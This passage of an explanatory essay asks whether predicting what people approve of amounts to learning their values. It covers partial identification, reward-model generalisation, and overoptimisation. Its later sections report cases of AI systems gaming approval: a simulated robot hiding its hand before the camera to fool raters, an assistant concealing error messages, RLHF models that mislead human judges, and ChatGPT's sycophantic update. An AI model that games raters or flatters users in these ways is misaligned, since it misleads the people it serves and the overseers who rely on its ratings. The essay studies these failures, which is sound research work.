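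All of these measures of welfare also assume that people's choices reveal what is good for them, apart from some noise. If Ruth is a tempted dieter, a correct estimate of the payoffs behind her late-night orders would measure how well they satisfy her temptations. Economists who use these models avoid the harder part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by assuming a planner. Even so, they can predict some changes without being able to tell whether those changes will do people good.

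A record of correctly predicting what users will choose is therefore weak evidence of how much an AI system benefits them. A developer might look for another source of data, as the land-use study did. For example, the price Ruth would pay to keep her assistant would be some evidence of its total value to her, though only by her own judgement at the time.

### Reporting a range

A researcher who trusts none of the available assumptions can report every answer that fits the data. The economist Charles Manski has developed this approach, called partial identification, since the late 1980s. Missing data provide the simplest example.

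Suppose a grocery company asks 100 customers whether they are pleased with its assistant. Sixty say yes, 20 say no and 20 do not reply. The share of customers who are pleased could be anywhere from 60%, if everyone who did not reply is displeased, to 80%, if they are all pleased. A survey of a million people with the same response rate would leave a range just as wide.

The company could assume that the missing customers resemble those who answered, and report that 75% were pleased. That might be too high if unhappy people tend not to reply. A weaker assumption, which is easier to believe, is that the missing customers are no more pleased than those who answered. This narrows the range to between 60% and 75%. Manski's method shows readers how much of the precision comes from the data and how much from each assumption.

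The same method works for the firm if a researcher assumes only that neither the entry cost nor the fixed cost is negative. As the assumed entry cost rises, the fixed cost that fits the data falls, reaching zero when the entry cost is 113.5. The entry cost must therefore be between 0 and 113.5, so a 10% cut lowers it by between 0 and 11.35. When demand is low, the chance of entry after the cut is between 72.99% and 99.81%, and the firm gains between 0 and 89.756.

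That range is wide, but it shows that the cut will not discourage entry, whereas the model with no scrap value wrongly predicted that it would. The range also excludes that model, which requires a negative entry cost. Better information would narrow the range considerably. If records showed that used equipment never sells for more than 20, the entry cost could be at most 18.5 and the cut worth at most 1.85.

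*Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to realistic models, which may have far more states. It describes all the payoffs that fit both the data and some mild restrictions, such as that profits rise with demand. If the researcher wants a single number, such as the average effect of a subsidy on welfare, the possible answers form an interval. A computer can find the ends of the interval by searching for the payoffs that make the number as low and as high as possible, so the researcher never has to choose one set of payoffs.

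Predicted behaviour is often less uncertain than the number of unknown payoffs suggests. In models that describe payoffs with a few parameters, changing one parameter leaves predicted behaviour uncertain along at most one dimension, even with thousands of states. This supports Marschak's advice to begin with the decision, since most of what the data cannot determine may be irrelevant to it.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues applied their method to a well-known study of subsidies for exporters. The study concluded that subsidies for export revenue gave the highest net return, followed by subsidies for the fixed costs of exporting and then subsidies for starting to export, but it had set fixed costs and scrap values to zero. When ranges replace single estimates, the ranking holds under weaker assumptions, as long as scrap values do not vary with conditions. If they can vary, subsidies for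 starting to export could give the highest return.

There is some reason to doubt the restriction. In earlier work, Kalouptsidi used the prices of new ships and of ships sold for demolition, and found that scrap values vary dramatically with market conditions. Exporting firms may be different, but a government that sees the ranges at least knows which fact to investigate before it chooses a subsidy.

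A range can also be too wide to guide a decision. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) notes that partial identification may yield no recommendation, especially when there are many possible actions, and someone who has to act then needs another rule for choosing.

### What this implies for human feedback

Training from human feedback usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as the standard economic model of a single choice. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues note that their framework covers single choices as a special case. More kinds of prediction are safe in this case because nothing depends on later states, but predictions involving percentage changes or new options are still a problem.

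Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to prefer a harmless answer with a score of 3 to a harmful one with a score of 4. Subtracting 2 points from the harmful answer's score works, and halving it also seems to work, since both reduce it to 2. But the scores would fit the comparisons equally well if they were all 10 points lower, at −7 and −6. Halving the harmful answer's score would then raise it to −3, further above the harmless answer's, while subtracting 2 points would lower it to −8 and still give the right order.

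A rule that the chatbot must decline to answer when its best answer scores below 3 has the same defect, because the comparisons do not determine where zero is. Developers could fix this by including "no answer" among the options that people compare. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people who read serial fiction online that uses a similar solution. The study sets the payoff of leaving the site to zero, which is more credible than most such assumptions because someone who leaves neither pays nor reads any more.

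The economic results support using a learned reward function to choose among familiar answers, even though the comparisons only partially identify it. They give less support for using it elsewhere. In their survey of inferring rewards from behaviour, Rawat and Rust warn that predictions about new conditions depend on assumptions that are hard to verify. A self-driving car whose reward function mixes what drivers want with how city traffic behaves may do well in the city and fail in the countryside. Inferring a reward function would then have no advantage over copying behaviour.

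In one study, economists estimated a model from families in Mexico who had not been offered payments for sending their children to school. The model then accurately predicted how families in a field experiment responded to the payments. This is stronger evidence for the model than a good fit to past data, because the families in the data had never faced the condition it predicted. Developers could test reward models similarly by leaving a whole type of situation out of the training data and comparing the models' predictions with what people say about it.

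The comparison with economics is too pessimistic about AI in one respect. Rawat contrasts an "inference culture" in economics, where the goal is to understand the world, with a "control culture" in reinforcement learning, where the goal is to act in it. Economists mostly work with whatever choices people happened to make, while engineers can often generate the data they need. A company unsure whether Ruth prefers nuts to chips can offer her both tomorrow, but a government cannot easily try ten different car taxes.

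The comparison is too optimistic in other respects. The economic results assume that people plan well and know how their actions affect the future. Rawat and Rust question this assumption, observing that people cannot be perfect planners if a computer beats all of them at chess. They cite a study of professional tennis players that attributes poor choices of serve to mistaken beliefs about what wins points. The researchers could separate beliefs from preferences because it was safe to assume that the players wanted to win. Nobody can make such a simple assumption about everything a person wants from a general-purpose assistant. The ranges economists report allow for unknown payoffs but usually not for unknown mistakes, so a range for Ruth's values that allowed for both would be wider.

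Economists also usually ask about one change specified in advance, such as a 10% cut in the cost of entry. They can check whether the data determine the answer before anyone relies on it. An AI system that searches thousands of possible actions needs forecasts that hold for whichever one it selects, which may be unlike any action people have judged before.

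## Do accurate predictions of approval hold up in unfamiliar situations?

An assistant correctly predicts Ruth's ratings for a year before she is diagnosed with diabetes. The diagnosis changes what she asks and how she judges the answers, and her past ratings don't reflect these changes. The assistant did not cause them, but it could create other unfamiliar situations by searching for the highest-scoring action.

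### Approved because true, or because it sounds expert

Suppose the company trained its predictor on customers' comparisons of answers about nutrition. In every pair, one answer was true and written in a confident, technical style, while the other was false and vague. Customers preferred the first answer 88% of the time. One predictor could give an answer two points for being true, and another could give it two points for the confident, technical style. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-point lead gives an answer an 88% chance of being preferred, so both predictors would fit the data. Both would also pass a test on new pairs of the same kind, so collecting more such pairs would not distinguish them.

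Ruth now asks whether she can keep drinking orange juice. One answer correctly says, in plain words, that juice raises blood sugar quickly. Another falsely claims, in technical language, that natural sugars do not affect people with diabetes. The first predictor gives the plain answer an 88% chance of winning her approval, and the second gives it 12%.

Which predictor is right depends on when Ruth judges the answers. Tonight she cannot check either one, so the second predictor may forecast her rating correctly. Once she has measured her blood sugar, the first will probably do better. The company could tell the predictors apart by collecting pairs in which the true answer has the less appealing style, and by asking customers to check the facts before judging. But length, politeness and agreement with the customer's opinions might also correlate with truth in the training data, and nobody can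 list every such feature in advance.

Reward models for robots make mistakes of this kind. *Position* (2026), which argues that these models need examples of bad behaviour, compared how people and three reward models ranked robots' attempts at various tasks. The models' rankings matched people's less closely as the tasks demanded finer execution, better timing or attention to unstated constraints, but the models still predicted high rewards. They gave too much weight to signs of progress that had only correlated with success in training, and too little to the faults that made people reject an attempt.

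### How far old data reach

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines how much an agent's past choices reveal about its choices in a changed environment. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. Blood pressure also affects how patients do. An observer knows how often each treatment has worked, that the AI has learned the same facts, and that it aims for as many good outcomes as possible. The AI then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that guarantees good blood pressure, and the observer tries to predict which treatment it will choose.

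In the old data, 40% of patients had good blood pressure anyway. Treatment A worked for all of them and treatment B for half. The data don't show how the other 60% would respond once a drug had corrected their blood pressure. As with the customers who did not reply to the grocery company's survey, this leaves only a range. Treatment A's overall success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and B's from 20% to 80%. The AI might therefore expect A to do better than B by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40.

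Bellot and colleagues describe two models of the patients that both match the old data exactly. Under the new drug, A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20% in the first model, while A succeeds 40% and B 80% in the second. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has learned, so the observer cannot predict the AI's choice.

The observer could make the prediction if the new condition had been common enough before. Suppose 90% of the patients had good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. Treatment A would then succeed between 90% and 100% of the time, and B between 45% and 55%, so the observer could be sure the AI would choose A.

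In this example, the observer knows exactly what the AI wants but not what it believes the treatments do. The same arithmetic would apply to an assistant predicting which treatment Ruth would approve of. Even an assistant that had recovered her values could fail to predict her approval in new conditions, because her approval also depends on what she believes.

### New people and new questions

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models of underlying preferences predict more reliably than flexible predictors when conditions change. It used data on certainty equivalents, the sure amounts of money that people consider as good as a gamble. Someone who would accept $3, but no less, in place of an even chance of $10 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of $3. The data covered 44 groups of participants from 14 papers, and 30 of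 the groups came from a single study of 30 countries.

Andrews and colleagues compared two economic theories with two general-purpose learning methods that contain no theory of how people think about gambles. Their version of expected utility theory has one adjustable number, which sets how much a person dislikes risk. Cumulative prospect theory has up to four, and allows for people giving small probabilities too much weight. The learning methods were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies on the most similar gambles in the training data.

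Within a single group, the learning methods were slightly better. Both beat the economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups, although prospect theory's errors were on average only 6% larger than the random forest's.

The methods' ranking changed when the researchers trained each method on one group and tested it on another. An earlier version of the paper, by Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), gives each error as a multiple of the lowest error any of the methods achieved when fitted to the new group. Leaving out the best and worst 5% of cases, prospect theory's errors ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 times that minimum, and the random forest's from 1.02 to 6.42 times. The random forest often transferred well, but its largest errors were much larger than prospect theory's.

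The groups differed in who took part and which gambles they considered, and these differences had separate effects. In the study of 30 countries, people in each country valued almost the same 28 gambles, and the economic theories and the learning methods transferred between countries about equally well. When the researchers rearranged the same data so that each approach learned from one gamble and predicted the value of others, the economic theories did much better than the learning methods.

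Andrews and colleagues explain the difference with a simplified example. Suppose a decision tree and expected utility theory are both fitted to a single fact, that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. The tree then predicts $3 for every gamble, while the theory uses the $3 to estimate how much people dislike risk. A new gamble pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The theory predicts just under $11, but the tree still predicts $3. If a second group values the original gamble at $4, both methods predict $3 and are wrong by the same amount.

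The comparison is somewhat unfair to modern predictors. The learning methods started with no prior knowledge and were trained on only one group, and their disadvantage shrank when they could learn from three. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how people make choices. So the study shows that predicting answers to new questions requires some structure that connects the questions, but it doesn't show whether a large, flexible model can learn that structure.

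Nor does prospect theory separate values from mistakes. In one version of the theory, people treat a probability p as if it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If γ is 0.5, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 9%, so someone who is otherwise neutral about risk would pay about $9 for a 1% chance of $100. If Ruth pays that much for a raffle ticket with those odds and that prize, she may be misjudging her chances, or she may enjoy a week of hoping to win. The theory predicts the same price in both cases, so it can accurately predict what she would pay for new gambles without showing whether an assistant should buy her the ticket.

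### A damaged robot and a misplaced coin

An early robotics experiment is a well-known argument for learning goals rather than copying behaviour. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017), a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, demonstrated how to run forwards. One system learned to imitate its movements. Another inferred a reward function that could depend only on the robot's state, not its actions, so the function could not simply reward the demonstrated movements.

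With the ant intact, imitation worked better than inferring a reward. The imitator scored 1,359, close to the demonstrator's 1,538, while the system that inferred rewards only for states scored 1,089. The researchers then shrank and disabled the ant's two front legs. The imitator did not move forwards and scored −59. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 130, because it learned to turn the ant's body and crawl on its hind legs. A policy trained on the true reward scored 316.

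Rawat and Rust describe imitation as the counterpart of reduced-form work in economics, and it had the same weakness here because the demonstrations didn't include a damaged ant. The inferred reward was closer to the goal, and it also allowed a new policy to practise with the damaged body, whereas the imitator had to use its old movements straight away. An assistant that meets Ruth in the week after her diagnosis may not get any practice. Inferring the reward also relied on the assumption that the true reward depended only on the state, which happened to suit the task.

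A system can also remain capable in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal, one that coincided with the intended goal during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the far right of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. The training rewards had been correct, but they fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well.

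A reward model can carry a fault from one subject to many others. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports on reward models trained to prefer harmful answers in 1,000 comparisons from a single subject. The model trained on medicine preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs about other subjects, with 97% for law and 95% for sport, but only 55% for relationships. A model trained on finance did so in 95% of pairs about other subjects. The medical comparisons fitted both a narrow rule about medicine and a broad preference for harm, and the model mostly learned the broad one. The same tendency might help developers whose labels are right, since a few good examples could teach a general preference. But a test confined to medicine would not have revealed which rule the model had learned.

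### Reward models on new topics and new raters

Even on ordinary chatbot requests, a reward model's accuracy varies a good deal with the topic. *DualEval* (2026), which uses reward models to help compare language models, checked two reward models against people's choices between pairs of answers. It counted only pairs with a clear winner, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Topic | Number of pairs | Public reward model | Proprietary reward model |
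|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 57% | 74% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 71% | 88% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 66% | 72% |
| Generic | 376 | 60% | 74% |

A developer who tested the public model only on mathematics would have thought it useful, but on coding it did only slightly better than chance. The samples are small, so each figure could be off by several points.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied how a reward model performs outside its training data. They trained a small model on people's comparisons, used it to label further comparisons, and trained a larger model on those labels. This setup stands in for a future in which people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The researchers tested the larger model on new examples from the same dataset, and on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness, that had different requests,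 styles of answer and rules for raters.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the larger model was than the small one used to train it. The three rows use different training methods and models, so they show the range of results but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Training data and method | Gain on the same dataset | Gain on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless, standard training | +1.48 | +0.52 on RAIL |
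| HelpSteer3, labels guided by written principles | −15.67 | +9.95 on Anthropic Helpful, +6.25 on UltraFeedback |
| HelpSteer3, training that preserves the model's earlier representations | +0.33 | −2.61 on Anthropic Helpful, +4.69 on UltraFeedback |

The gain on familiar data was a poor predictor of the gain on unfamiliar data, and in the second row the two had opposite signs. Le and colleagues developed the last method, which penalises the larger model if training on comparisons moves its internal representation of an answer far from the original. Their theory is that a narrow set of comparisons can overwrite broadly useful knowledge. The method was best or equal best in 41 of 60 comparisons between methods, but it did not guarantee a gain on every dataset. The larger models had only about 8 billion parameters, so more capable ones might do better on unfamiliar data.

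A model may do poorly on a second dataset because the raters have different preferences, rather than because it has misunderstood something. If one set of raters likes brief answers and another likes thorough ones, no single ranking can satisfy both. Andrews and colleagues could separate the effect of new people from the effect of new questions because people in 30 countries had valued the same gambles. Datasets of chatbot answers usually differ in both their raters and their questions.

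One way to predict what new people would approve of is to adapt the predictor to each person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that a fixed reward model will do worse with raters whose preferences were absent from its training data, and that retraining it for them is slow and expensive. The paper proposes a model that uses a few of a new person's choices to adjust its scores for that person.

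Other researchers try to simulate individuals in more detail. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use each transcript to answer survey questions as that person would. The model matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as participants matched their own answers two weeks later. People's own consistency is a sensible benchmark, because a forecast of someone's verdict can't be more reliable than the verdict itself.

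These methods help with a new customer who makes familiar requests. The assistant already knows Ruth, but her requests are new since her diagnosis, and everything it has read about her dates from before then. It could still learn from other people with diabetes, as long as her reactions resemble theirs. For an event that nobody has experienced, there would be no such people to learn from.

### Whether values have a structure

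de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. People care about far more than their behaviour ever shows. De Font-Reaulx would hate to find a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had occasion to run away from one. Statistical methods can predict which unfamiliar songs someone will like, because millions of other listeners have left data. They are least reliable for unprecedented events, including the catastrophes that a powerful AI would most need to avoid.

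Yet people predict each other's reactions to such events easily. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger, the cousin of France's president, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom either. The explanation offered is that we value many things for what they lead to, so an observer can infer new values from old ones. If o is an outcome, r(o) its value in itself, and x each further outcome it affects, then

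V(o) = r(o) + the sum over x of Impact(o, x)

The impact is the expected value of what happens with x if o occurs, minus the expected value if it does not. Suppose Ruth values having flu at −10 and avoiding it at 0, and believes a vaccine cuts her risk from 25% to 5%. The vaccine's impact is −0.5 − (−2.5) = 2. If the injection itself is worth −0.3 to her, being vaccinated is worth 1.7. If she learns she is already immune, that value falls to −0.3. A system that had stored only "Ruth likes being vaccinated" would keep offering her the injection.

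This is a good reason to expect some forecasts to stay accurate after large changes. An assistant that knows Ruth wants to keep her eyesight, and that uncontrolled diabetes can damage it, can predict that she will want to control her blood sugar, even though she has never mentioned it. The argument is most convincing for catastrophes, which would ruin nearly everything that people care about. It helps less when the things Ruth cares about conflict. If the assistant knows that she values both health and pleasure, it can't tell from that alone whether she will give up orange juice. The formula also takes the basic values r as given, but an observer has to infer them from behaviour, which raises Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

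Generalisation also depends on which actions a system treats as alike. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a robot that is penalised for stealing candy and should learn to avoid other acts its owner considers similar. One of the paper's models predicts a new action's score from its similarity to actions with known scores. Suppose two known actions each scored −1 and have a similarity of 0.5 to each other. If the new action has a similarity of s to both, the model predicts a score of −2s/1.5. A person might put s at 0.6, which gives −0.8. A system that put s at 0.15 would predict −0.2 and so rate the new action as only slightly bad.

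Wynn and colleagues collected people's judgements of actions described in short texts, covering ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. They found that systems learned these values faster, took fewer harmful actions while learning and generalised better to actions they had not tried when their similarity judgements were closer to people's. Shared concepts therefore seem to help with prediction, though the systems were still learning to match people's judgements, which may be mistaken.

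### What robust prediction requires

A predictor that stayed accurate through every change would have to know a good deal about why people approve of things. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a theorem to this effect. A causal model describes which things affect which others, and so what would happen if someone changed one of them. The theorem considers an agent that makes a decision after learning how its environment has changed. If the agent would choose optimally after every change in a large class, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its success. If it would fall slightly short of optimal performance, its choices contain an approximate model, with errors roughly proportional to the shortfall, called regret. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out what to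 do after each change.

The proof uses the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a doctor gains 1 point by treating a patient who has a disease and loses 1 by treating a patient who does not. We tell the doctor that a patient comes from a certain ward with probability q, and otherwise from a group in which nobody is ill. If 80% of the patients on the ward have the disease, the expected gain from treatment is 0.6q − (1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 62.5%. A doctor who always switches at that point must in effect know the 80% figure. An observer can recover every probability in the model by mixing many different changes to the situation in this way.

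The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant feature of the environment, and the observer must know how the agent's success is measured. Even then, the theorem does not hold in a few finely balanced environments. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which is more realistic for a system that only forecasts Ruth's ratings than for one that acts on the forecasts and so influences her. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), later work has extended the result to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

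The theorem applies to forecasting approval if success means predicting the rating correctly. A predictor that stays accurate however truth and expert style vary must have learned how much each contributes to Ruth's approval. But the theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such a predictor. If truth and style always appear together in the training data, no one can tell from the data which of them causes approval, and no method can ensure accurate predictions when one appears without the other. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify.

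The theorem brings predicting what people would endorse closer to recovering their values. A predictor that worked in every situation would have to represent whatever produces Ruth's ratings, rather than rely on surface regularities in them. Someone who thinks good prediction recovers values could say that this representation must include her values.

A person's values may be among the causes in the model, but the model would not label them as values. Suppose it shows that Ruth approves of chips when she is tired and of fruit when she is rested, and that a reminder of her diagnosis makes her approve of fruit in either state. The model includes tiredness, rest and the reminder as causes of her verdict, but it doesn't mark tiredness as a source of error or concern for her health as a value. Someone who thinks that tired people are more honest about what they enjoy could accept the same model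 and draw the opposite conclusion. The model also fits the tempted dieter and her exact opposite equally well.

A causal model does make a normative assumption easier to apply. If Ruth decides that her rested judgement should count, the assistant can use the model to predict what she would say when rested, even in a month when she never is. A predictor that had only learned which verdicts usually go with which evenings could not do this reliably.

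## What happens when a system optimises for the approval it predicts?

Ruth's assistant searches for the answer with the highest predicted rating, which leads it away from ordinary answers. Some answers get extremely high predicted ratings because they are very good, and others because the predictor has made a mistake.

Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 different answers to Ruth's question about orange juice, and its predictor gives 9,999 of them exactly the score she would. The remaining answer is harmful. Ruth would see that at once and score it −10, but the predictor scores it +10. Averaged over all the answers, that 20-point error gives a mean absolute error of 20/10,000, or 0.002. If no other answer scores above 9, the assistant sends the harmful one.

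A developer who tested the predictor on 100 random answers from this set would have a 99% chance of finding no error. The assistant sends the harmful answer every time, because it searches all 10,000 for the highest score. If it chose the highest-scoring of 100 random answers instead, it would send the harmful one only 1% of the time.

Small errors also distort the search, but they may do no harm. The danger comes from large errors about bad answers. Suppose all 10,000 answers deserve a score of 0, and the predictor's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest predicted score will typically be close to 4. The assistant will predict that Ruth will be delighted with that answer, but it will be no better or worse than the rest.

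In the example with the harmful answer, the predictor is wrong about what Ruth would approve of. The assistant can also fail when every prediction is right. Ruth may approve of a bad answer because it misled her, or the assistant may have changed her until she approves of things she used to reject. A better predictor would not prevent either failure.

### Low error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) study how far a reward model's average error limits the regret of a policy that optimises for the model's reward. They call low error combined with high regret an error-regret mismatch.

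Low error does guarantee low regret if the error is low enough and the data give every possible action some weight, but in Ruth's case the error would have to be extremely low. Suppose her best answer scores 9 and the harmful one scores 19 points less. For the assistant to prefer the harmful answer, the predictor must overrate it, underrate the best one, or both, by at least 19 points in total. Spread over 10,000 equally likely answers, that is a mean error of 0.0019, so a predictor with a smaller error could not have caused this loss. To guarantee a loss below one point, the mean error would have to be under 0.0001. A question about juice has far more than a billion possible answers, and even with only a billion, the mean error would have to be under a billionth.

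Fluri and colleagues also prove that for any fixed error level above zero, some realistic datasets allow a reward model to stay within that level and still lead to high regret. A bad behaviour that seldom appears in the data is enough to cause this. If there are 1,000 separate bad behaviours, at least one must make up no more than 0.1% of the data, however developers collect the data. A reward model can be very wrong about that behaviour with little effect on its average error.

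The theorem shows that such reward models exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

### Limiting the search

Developers usually restrain the optimisation with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, which is normally the model as it was before this stage of training. This is a form of regularisation. If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under it gives each answer a probability in proportion to

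(its probability under the reference policy) × e^(predicted score / λ)

The larger λ is, the closer the system stays to its earlier behaviour instead of pursuing high scores. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give any of the 10,000 answers. The predictor correctly gives 999 of them a 5 and 9,000 a 0. The harmful answer still has a predicted score of 10 and a true score of −10.

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Chance of the harmful answer | Average predicted score | Average true score |
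|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.06% | 1.16 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 12.3% | 5.36 | 2.91 |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 9.78 | −9.35 |

As the penalty weakens, the predicted score keeps rising, while the true score rises and then collapses. A moderate penalty gets most of the benefit with little risk, but a developer who sees only the predicted scores cannot tell how strong a moderate penalty should be.

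Fluri and colleagues prove that an error-regret mismatch can persist under this kind of penalty, because the score a rare answer needs to overcome the penalty grows much more slowly than the answer's rarity. Suppose a harmful answer has one chance in a million under the reference policy and every other answer scores 0. With λ at 1, a predicted score of 13.8 gives the harmful answer an even chance of selection. If its true score is −10, this error adds only 0.000024 to the reward model's average error.

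Experiments with language models have found the rise and fall shown in the table. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses "overoptimisation" for the stage where raising the predicted score further lowers the true score.

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Accurate measurements need a great many ratings, so the researchers let a "gold-standard" reward model stand in for people. They trained other reward models on its labels, optimised language models for those, and checked the results against the gold standard. If d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the true score after reinforcement learning followed

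R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on factors such as the reward model's size and the amount of its training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true score rises to about 1.36 at d = 2.7, returns to its starting level at d = 7.4, and then keeps falling.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of people's. One feature the models learned to rely on was length. Correcting for length during training did not solve the problem and may have made it worse, which suggests that developers cannot rely on removing known errors one at a time.

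Being able to identify human values in principle would not necessarily have prevented this failure, because a real system would still have to estimate them from limited data and would make errors. The theorem from Fluri and colleagues applies to any learned reward function, including one that its developers regard as an estimate of someone's values. Only a nearly exact estimate would have kept the assistant from choosing the harmful answer.

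### Accurate forecasts of a misled person

If Ruth would approve of the false answer about natural sugars tonight, before she can check it, a predictor that forecasts a high rating is correct. An assistant that optimises for that rating will send her the false answer.

OpenAI described an early case in a 2017 post on the backflip research. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and people judged its attempts through a camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters approved because they could not see the depth of the scene.

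Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when people judge behaviour they can only partly observe. Suppose an assistant installs software, and half of its attempts fail. A rater who reads an honest log gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, for an average of 0.5. If the assistant hides all error messages, the rater always sees a clean log. A rater who believes that a clean log means success nine times in ten then gives an average of 0.9. Training on these ratings would favour hiding the errors. They call this deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which a system gives up some real performance to make its good work more visible. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on human feedback must lead to at least one of the two.

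If the developers know exactly what the raters could see, they can sometimes correct for the raters' limited view. Lang and colleagues show that the feedback then determines the true reward up to a constant in some cases, but leaves it ambiguous in others.

The system's view may also be incomplete. In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, Zolnouri and Cayci (2026) study a learner that has to infer hidden facts, such as a user's goals or mood, from what the user types. Ruth might ask about juice in the same words before and after her diagnosis, but want different answers. Zolnouri and Cayci separate the error that shrinks as people make more comparisons from the error caused by the learner's faulty model of those facts, which more comparisons do not remove. This second error makes the system mispredict approval, whereas a rater with an obstructed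 view can mislead even a system that predicts approval perfectly.

People can also be misled when all the relevant text is in front of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered questions about long passages or solved programming problems. Ordinary training from human feedback, with no instruction to deceive, made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programming problems. People might have caught more of the errors if they had been given a whole day.

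An assistant that knew what Ruth values and what juice does to blood sugar could have avoided sending her the false answer, if it had acted on that knowledge rather than on the rating it expected. An assistant could also have avoided this without identifying her values, by predicting what she would say after measuring her blood sugar.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

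The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said this signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But in statements quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company said its changes had weakened its main reward signal and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI had some warning. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a few testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", though nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because users had rated it well in A/B tests, which give some people the new version and others the old one. Those tests may have correctly measured users' immediate approval, but OpenAI was wrong to treat that approval as evidence that the model was good for people.

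Earlier experiments had found that judgements of single answers can favour flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested a reward model Anthropic had used for its chatbot Claude 2. When a user held a mistaken belief, the reward model scored an answer that agreed with the mistake above a brief, truthful correction 95% of the time. A more helpful correction usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but for the most difficult misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

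Flattery can also spread even when training doesn't reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies traits that happen to accompany the quality that training rewards. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, and 30% of the good answers and 10% of the poor ones contain flattery, or 20% overall. If training makes good answers twice as common as poor ones, flattery rises to 23%, although no rater cared about it. The paper calculates such shifts with the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how traits change under natural selection, and tests the equation on a simple simulated policy and on small language models.

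OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the change came from users who enjoyed flattery and how much from this sort of side effect. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training methods and explicitly steer the model away from sycophancy. It also said that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single personality could suit them all.

### Changing the person who approves

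An assistant could raise Ruth's ratings by making her easier to please. It might persuade her that she is always right about food and then agree with everything she says. Her later ratings would be sincere, and a predictor could forecast them accurately.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how flattery from AI models affects people. The 11 models they studied endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a flattering model left people more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants still rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured attitudes soon after people used the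 model, so they do not show how long the changes last.

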